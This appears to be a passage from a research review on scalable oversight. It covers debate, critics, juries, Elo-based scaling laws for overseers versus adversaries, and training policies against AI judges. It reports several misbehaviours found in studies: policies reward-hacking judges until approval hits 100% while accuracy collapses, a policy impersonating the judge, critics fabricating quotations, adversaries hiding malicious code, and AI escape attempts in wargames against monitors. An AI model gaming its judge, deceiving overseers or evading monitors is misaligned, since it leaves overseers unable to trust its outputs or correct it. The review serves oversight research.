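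### Answers newer than the training data

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends testing on tasks like those used in sandwiching and on research that people finished after the model's training data cutoff. Kirgis and colleagues ran tests of the second kind, called "shadow evaluations", in which they gave agents the questions from unpublished papers.

*Proof of Time* (2026) applies the same idea to judgements of research. It gives models only the evidence available before a cutoff date and scores their forecasts against what happened afterwards, such as how many citations a paper received or whether it won an award. It has more than 30,000 items yet needs few expert opinions. But the answers depend on how long the researchers wait before collecting them, and a citation count measures how much attention a paper received, not whether its claims are true.

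Following a trend across successive policies is also hard because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a fixed set of tasks stops being new for later models. Suppose assisted judges are right about 80% of one policy's conclusions when the questions come from research published this spring. The next policy has read that research, so the experimenter needs a new set of questions, and on that set the judges score 75%. Either the judges have fallen behind or the new questions are harder. Having the judges assess the older policy on both sets would help to separate the two explanations, since both sets are new to that policy.

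Proof checkers and tests can show whether work is correct, even when it is beyond what people have managed themselves. An experimenter can hide the result from an AI-assisted judge and compare it with the judge's conclusion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used code and logic tasks of this kind. However, people have the least need for a judge in fields where work can be checked this way.

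### Rating the overseer and the adversary

None of these tests reaches far beyond human ability, so any claim about superhuman policies requires extrapolation. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to do this with numbers. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary who tries to get something past the overseer. Each model plays both roles against many others and receives a separate Elo rating for each, the kind of rating chess players have. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the adversary's is *A*, the overseer wins with probability

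1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*A* − *O*)/400</sup>).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

The next step is to relate these ratings to general ability *g*. Engels and colleagues measure this by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. They expect a flat stretch, then a slope, then another flat stretch:

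*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂.

When general ability is below *g*₁, the rating stays at *E*₁ because the model is too weak to play at all. Above *g*₂, it stays at *E*₂ because the model's play can't improve any further. In between, each point of general ability adds α points to the rating. The curve fitted well on a simple counting game with a known best strategy, though some weaker models deviated from it.

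The overseer and the adversary each have their own slope, and the difference between the two indicates whether oversight keeps pace. Call the slopes *m*<sub>O</sub> and *m*<sub>A</sub>. If both sides gain *x* points of general ability, the overseer's lead changes by

(*m*<sub>O</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>)*x*.

If the overseer's slope is 0.5, the adversary's is 1, and they start evenly matched, the overseer wins 43% of the time after both sides gain 100 points and 24% of the time after both gain 400. If only the adversary improves, the overseer's lead shrinks by *m*<sub>A</sub>*x*, whatever the overseer's slope. This is the case for an unaided human judge, because people do not become more able with each generation of models. Better AI assistants are meant to make the human side improve as models do.

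Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In debate, a judge decides between two debaters, who act as the adversary. In code auditing, the overseer looks for a hidden malicious function. In the wargames, which are simulated stories, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability.

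| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Code auditing | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

The result for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while a random overseer would almost never win the other games. In the wargames, the overseer's rating rose with general ability and the adversary's hardly did, but the adversary's starting lead was so large that this favourable slope didn't help much at a gap of 400 points. In code auditing, more capable adversaries won more often because they were better at writing malicious code that worked. They were no better at hiding the code that did work.

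The percentages are rough for other reasons too. Researchers told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to, and much of the malicious code would have been obvious to a person. The estimates also assume that the lines continue without reaching the upper plateau.

### Several small steps instead of one large one

The estimates in the table already allow for one possible remedy, which is to oversee in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the policy. Plans for each generation of AI to help check its successor depend on this working.

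To see when the remedy helps, suppose that the policy is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and that both slopes are 1. Suppose also that the domain gap, which is the policy's rating as an adversary minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer, is 0. The two are then evenly matched in the game, which is possible only if the game favours overseers. The first overseer would have a 400-point lead against an adversary of its own general ability.

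With *n* equal steps, each overseer faces a model 400/*n* points more able than itself, so its lead is 400 − 400/*n*. Every step has to succeed, and the overall chance is

[1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(1 − 1/*n*)</sup>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
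| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Going from one step to two helps because the overseer's chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 76%, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. Adding more steps raises that chance by less and less, and never above the 91% an overseer would achieve against an equal. Each added step is also another opportunity to fail.

If the game does not favour the overseer, splitting oversight into smaller steps makes it less likely to succeed. For example, when an overseer and a model of equal ability are evenly matched and the domain gap is 400 points, the overseer succeeds 9.1% of the time in one step and 5.8% in two. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. Before relying on a chain of AI overseers, developers would therefore need evidence that each one can reliably catch a model as able as itself.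 The formula also treats failures at different steps as independent, but closely related models might share a blind spot, and an adversary that got past one overseer would then probably get past the rest.

### What would count as scaling

Assisted evaluation is scaling if its verdicts stay accurate as the capability gap widens, stay accurate when developers train the policy on them, and are more accurate than the policy's own claims.

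The first test requires results at several gap sizes, with the tasks and judges held as constant as possible. Bowman's experiment provides a result at only one size. Even if that result is encouraging, it cannot show whether results hold steady or get worse as the gap grows.

For the second test, researchers need to measure the judge repeatedly while training goes on. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, does this with a "fooled fraction":

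(*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀),

where *f*₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and *f* the share it accepts later. The result is 0 if training has not affected the judge and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics against judges of various sizes. Against the smaller policy, a judge with 7 billion parameters went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, a fooled fraction of about 0.37. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters went from 45% to 99%, a fooled fraction of about 0.98.

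Wang also asked whether the gap between judge and policy determines how quickly this happens. In one planned comparison, the judge that was further ahead of its policy was fooled 3.5 times *sooner*, and a second comparison pointed the same way. How deeply a judge was fooled depended less on the gap than on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. Twelve pairs of judge and policy were too few to separate the two explanations firmly, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policies they judged, so the experiment does not cover superhuman policies. Still, the results are a reason to report the judge's own ability along with the gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it was at first.

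The third test is easy to overlook, because assisted accuracy can rise for no better reason than that the policy has improved. Let the policy be right on a share *a* of questions. Suppose that the judge corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The judge beats deference only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*.

When the policy is right 90% of the time, a judge who changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones has to correct more than 45% of its wrong answers to raise overall accuracy. When the policy is right 99% of the time, the same judge lowers overall accuracy even after correcting every wrong answer. In the following invented example, both methods become more accurate as the policy improves, but only the first continues to help.

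| Policy alone | Assisted judge, method 1 | Assisted judge, method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 82% |
| 85% | 91% | 87% |
| 95% | 97% | 94% |

Method 1 removes 40% of the policy's errors each time. Method 2 starts out equally good and ends up adding errors.

People often fail this test. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested AI help on 122 questions its system was unsure about. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

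Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and used it more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings, reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost by following its bad advice. But unaided reviewers did worse than the assistant on every requirement they checked. If help closes only part of that gap, the assistant alone would still be more accurate than the reviewers it helps.

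Deference has an obvious defect that average accuracy conceals. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. Since current models are mostly truthful, it would beat any real oversight method that used a weak judge. But the model would earn just as much by lying. They therefore propose to measure how much better a model does by telling the truth:

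log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so its score is 0. This measure is closer to what matters in training, but it relies on models that convincingly play an honest or dishonest role when told to.

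A good oversight method should therefore be more accurate than deferring to the policy when the policy is honest, and should keep a dishonest policy from gaining by lying. A method that did only the second might still be worth having as a safeguard, despite some loss of accuracy.

### Signs that oversight is stalling

The plainest sign would be that assisted accuracy falls as the gap widens or as training continues. Two other signs might appear earlier.

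Rising confidence in wrong verdicts is one sign that oversight is falling behind. Researchers can measure it by asking judges how sure they are of each verdict and looking separately at the verdicts that were wrong. Suppose judges are 60% sure of their wrong verdicts with one generation of models and 85% sure with the next, while their accuracy stays at 80%. They make as many mistakes as before, but they are less likely to ask for a second opinion on them.

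The other is that judges can no longer assess the critiques. To detect this, researchers can give judges a mix of true and false critiques and compare how often they confirm each. A judge who confirms 90% of the true critiques and 20% of the false ones is checking them, while one who confirms 90% of both is merely trusting the assistant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that some model judges checked the work far less once a critic took part, because they treated its objections as testimony. It proposes two questions to settle before using such a system: "does the critic beat the judge, and will the judge verify it?"

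### Testing what people understand

Companies can also look for these signs in their own work, where the correct answers aren't known in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. One measure it proposes is a retrospective, in which a company works out, after a defect comes to light, who or what had reviewed the work and how long the defect went unnoticed. This provides ground truth about real work, but only late and only for defects that somebody finds.

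In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, proposed testing whether a company's staff understand its work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research or software, study it, and call in the staff responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the staff would have to explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and what its results mean, without using AI to produce their answers. Each important part would need at least one person present who understood it. The staff would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had filled the gaps in their understanding.

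A small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on one in twenty, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They examined changes to open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. The typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code. Reviewers may have paid less attention, but some of the code may also have needed fewer comments.

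They also suggest using the audits to test scalable oversight, by checking whether people who use its methods still understand the work. This avoids the need for ground truth, but how well people understand work doesn't always match how well they judge it. Staff may explain a design fluently and still miss its flaw, while most mathematicians who accept the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 have not studied its argument. The auditors must also understand the work well enough to grade the answers, so audits can detect when staff understand it less well than other experts do, but not when no expert understands it. No company has yet tried these audits.

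### Results that would mislead

An experiment can seem to show that oversight keeps pace when it does not, most often because the task has become too easy. Once neither the overseer nor the adversary can get any better at the task, as in noughts and crosses, the success rate stays the same however much more capable the adversary becomes. That result isn't evidence about tasks on which the adversary can still improve. A researcher can guard against this problem by checking that stronger models still do better at the task than weaker ones.

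Hidden information can inflate a method's results in another way. In many debate experiments, the debaters can read a story and the judge cannot. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that a judge who hears nothing is then a weak baseline, because almost any quotation from the story would help. These experiments usefully test whether a judge can learn facts from a source that may be lying. But a judge of a superhuman policy may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate has sometimes had no effect, especially when nothing was hidden from the judge.

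A policy's accuracy during training can also mislead. In one of Wang's experiments, the share of randomly sampled answers that were correct rose by 23 percentage points in the first 50 steps, mostly because training made the policy more consistent in giving its usual answers rather than better at mathematics. When the policy always chose its most likely next word, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The same thing happened when Wang rewarded the policies for answers that were actually correct, so an early rise of this sort is not evidence that a judge is good or bad.

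## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger models

To test whether debate helps a judge, experimenters have often compared it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Usually the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer and makes it wrong half of the time, so a judge would be right half of the time by always believing the consultant. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a judge would be as accurate as the consultant by always believing it.

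### Debate about a text the judge cannot read

The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or a weaker model, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Debate made both kinds of judge more accurate, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. In a comparison setup, a single AI "consultant" argued for one answer without an opponent. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

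*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, including mathematics, programming and logic. It also tested how well the judge answered each question without help. On these tasks, debate did little better than the judge alone, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. When one debater could choose its side, debate helped the judge if that debater was wrong and hurt if it was right.

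Kenton and colleagues suggest that models may judge debates poorly because developers train them to answer questions directly. A simpler explanation is that the judges in their study, unlike those in the story experiments, had no hidden facts to learn from the debate.

### What makes a critique useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also tests debate without hiding information from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model, acting as critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks are 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work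 out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the same verdict. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

2*t* / (2*t* + *u* + *w*),

where *t* is the number of solutions the judge rightly calls correct, *u* the number it wrongly calls correct, and *w* the number it wrongly calls incorrect. The verdict "incorrect" has a matching score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

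| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer's model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge's gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
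| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions but rejected correct ones about as often as before. The gains in macro-F1 therefore don't seem to come merely from judges becoming stricter, which can raise the score even when a judge is guessing. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores about 40% when it accepts nine in ten and 50% when it accepts half.

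All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so the same-agent claim held even where debate was useless. Pairings succeeded when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the solution for itself. The successful judges had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

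One critique provided nearly all of the benefit. When the researchers removed the later rounds of argument, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second, independent consultant did not make up for the lack of a critic, so the benefit there did not come from extra computation alone.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the condition more simply, as a minimum level of judge ability, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the same research that they rewrote in June 2026 to include mathematics. If the judge's ability is what matters, developers need a better judge, but if the critic's advantage is what matters, a better critic might be enough.

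In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge had therefore learned to use advice from a better-informed critic, which is valuable as long as the critic is honest. Nobody had trained these critics to mislead, so the experiment could not show whether the judges would have noticed misleading advice.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested human judges and weaker AI judges in October 2026 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question asked whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic,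 such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Among the 507 human participants, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for those who read a debate about their own question and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% for those who questioned a single consultant. Each of the experiment's five conditions had roughly a hundred people, so each of these percentages could be off by about ten points. The evidence that debate improved people's verdicts is therefore reasonably good, but the final 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

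Of the participants who had read a debate about their own question, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right, but this rose to 74.0% among those who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more out of 100. An evaluator could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

Results for the AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that change could be due to chance. The models' training data probably covered the topics, since their starting scores were high. The contrast in the paper's title is therefore partly between judges who lacked the facts and judges who already had them, much like the contrast between the two studies of 2024. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They also instructed models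 to hold false beliefs, but they told the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the debate gave good reasons, which makes the results hard to interpret.

The statements were simple, and no specialist had checked them. The researchers also did not compare people's verdicts with the most obvious alternative, simply accepting Claude Opus 4.5's answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, did make this comparison, using older models. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that it was right on exactly three out of four. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its original answers.

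Half of these people first read arguments the model had written for both answers, which is a very short debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but overall they did not improve significantly more. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight. That comparison was not part of the original plan, so it needs confirming.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, researching each one online for up to about 20 minutes. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts thought that when GPT-4 was wrong, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a layperson in the right direction. But the list did not help, as people with it scored 73% and people without it scored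 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers paid at least $840 for each full set of verdicts, which were on average slightly less accurate than GPT-4's own.

This result counts against the critique claim, since people had time, money and a relevant suggestion and still missed most of the errors. But a suggestion such as "look up the exact meaning of this word" is less helpful than a critique from someone who knew of the error and could name it. GPT-4 hadn't detected that its answer was wrong, so it could only list places where an error might be.

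Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the data from Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people assisted by a model had outscored both the model alone and people alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. A plausible reason is that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. That strategy outscores both the person and the model without requiring any ability to judge the model's arguments, but it works only while people know some things the model doesn't.

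### Advisers who may change their minds

In a debate, each side has to keep defending its answer even after finding that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the models change their answers. Two strong models that have given different answers look for the source of their disagreement, reconsider it, and then keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

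The researchers used 620 graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers initially disagreed and one of them was right. Averaged over three sets of questions, two pairs of advisers and two judges, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always believing the stronger adviser | 64.6% |

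Debate did no better than choosing at random between the two proposed answers. Disagreement resolution did considerably better, but on average it was less accurate than always believing the stronger adviser. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as advisers it scored 67.6%, slightly above the stronger adviser's 64.9%, but with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it scored 56.5%, well below the stronger adviser's 64.4%.

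Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the method is most useful to weak judges. In a comparison of three judges, which used only one pair of advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better with the method than with debate, and the other two did about 3 points worse. With the method, a weak judge did nearly as well as a strong one, probably because it leaves the judge little to do. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607.

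Such a method passes on both the advisers' accuracy and their errors to the judge. If both advisers were dishonest, the judge would probably accept whatever they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest, and consider debate similarly vulnerable to dishonest ones. The study also left out every question on which the advisers began with the same wrong answer, so it did not test how the method handles shared errors.

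### Several judges instead of one

Theoretical guarantees for debate assume that the judge decides the last small step correctly. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right 64.8% of the time. But if each is right 40% of the time, because a misconception is common, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. A debater who can steer the argument toward common misconceptions would therefore benefit from a jury.

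Carro and colleagues tested juries on their ten topics. When they combined people's verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of identical AI judges did worse after discussion. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. When the group had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and playing different characters, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. The study does not show whether the different models or the different characters caused the improvement.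 Because the debaters argued for fixed statements, the study also could not test the case that most concerns Voudouris and colleagues, in which debaters search for whatever claims the jury will misjudge.

Research on AI judges outside debate gives a reason to expect little from larger panels. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of mistaken judges varies, from which one can work out what a panel is worth. If the errors of *K* equally good judges have correlation ρ, the panel reduces random error as much as

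*K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of a Qwen3 model on one test, and about 0.7 among copies of a MiniMax model. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.7 they are worth 1.35, and no number of judges would be worth more than 1.43. Choosing different models helps less than one might hope. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single judge.

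### Training a policy to satisfy the judge

All of these studies used models without further training, but oversight also has to work while models are being trained. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in 2024 that training could make models more convincing to people without making them more correct, and Zhou found the same with an AI judge. Wang repeated the experiment with judges of several sizes from different developers. The table gives results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters, after 150 steps of training on school mathematics.

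| Judge | Answers the judge accepts, before and after training | Answers that are correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The policy never became detectably better at mathematics, and with the weakest judges it became much worse while their approval rate rose to 100%. Developers who saw only the approval rate would have believed that training was going very well. The first three judges are about the same size, so size alone doesn't reliably predict how well a judge will remain accurate during training.

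Part of the failure might have been due to the policies rather than the judges. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the smaller of the two policies did not detectably improve. The larger one gained 5.4 percentage points, so it could have learned something from a better signal.

Many of the errors the judge missed were ordinary. In one answer, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Any reader could confirm that the total should be 41 once someone had pointed it out, so a critic might well have kept the judge from accepting the answer.

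### Training a critic along with the policy

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, but for years experimenters mostly tested it on models that had not been trained to debate. An early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used questions about stories that the judge could not read and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the study did not test whether such training improves a model's own answers.

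Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model to judge a stronger model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The stronger model acted as both the solver and a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

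The solver could improve while its judge got worse because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those with the higher reward. If a judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, pressure from the critic might lower these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge would then reject most correct solutions, but they would still receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones, so training would still favour them. Training without a critic tends to push both rates toward 100%, which removes the difference between them. A harsh judge can therefore be useful for training even if it is a poor way to decide whether finished work is sound.

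Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) reports the most encouraging result so far. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on difficult mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the policy's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same policy also wrote critiques, and its reward as critic was 1 − *r*. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the outcome.

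Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to add authoritative commentary and to write as if it were another participant in the exchange, such as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included this impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

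| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered about 45% of what the developers lost by relying on a judge instead of an answer key. The improvement of two percentage points is small, and the team considers the stability more important. Without the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use.

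The benefit depended on restricting the length of critiques. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won nearly every time, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. The team therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and thinks that without a measure like this, training with debate probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. A critic can easily report a wrong sum in 150 words, but might need more to explain why a carbon tax would drive factories abroad, and objections to superhuman work are likely to be longer still.

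Training did not make the critic honest, either. One version of its prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded anything, because conceding brought no reward. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fifty words, the critic made up quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them.

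Letting the policy reply to the critique helped when the judge was weakened, bringing the policy's accuracy close to what it reached with the normal judge and a single critique. Replies added nothing with the normal judge in this experiment, or in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The difference may be that a critic with a strong incentive to exaggerate gives the policy something to correct, while a critic that can freely agree does not.

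The team also trained a critic using the correct answers. It quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Evidently, a critic can reach the right verdict and still fail to convince the judge, even when it is rewarded for doing so.

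In another test, the team instructed the policy to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction, and accuracy peaked near its usual level. But this was a mild test, because the easiest way to win was to ignore the instruction and solve the problem, and a policy with a lasting aim of its own might respond differently. Debate also slowed training. The team had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the contest stable, and only about half of each batch went to improving solutions.

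### How much weaker the judges were

None of these studies placed its judge and policy on a common scale such as Elo ratings, but several reported how well each did the task alone. In DeepMind's training experiment, the judge solved 66.7% of new problems and the policy 74.7% at its best, a gap of 8 percentage points. The policy had started slightly behind the judge. In the programming experiments with fixed models, the gaps were 9 to 13 points. On the logic puzzles they were 32 and 50 points, and debate helped there too, which is the best evidence that a critic can help a judge who could rarely have solved the problem alone. But these puzzles are easier to check than to solve, because a judge can test a stated rule against the example grids. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study were 20 points behind the model and did no better than if they had copied its answers.

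The DeepMind team points out that small gaps may be realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next. But their judge and policy had similar designs and training, and a person overseeing a superhuman policy might fail in quite different ways.

No task in these studies was beyond human experts. People wrote the questions and answers about the stories, specialists wrote and checked many of the graduate-level science questions, and the mathematics problems resembled those school students solve in competitions. The experimenters needed an answer key, and none used a proof checker to get one for tasks that experts couldn't do.
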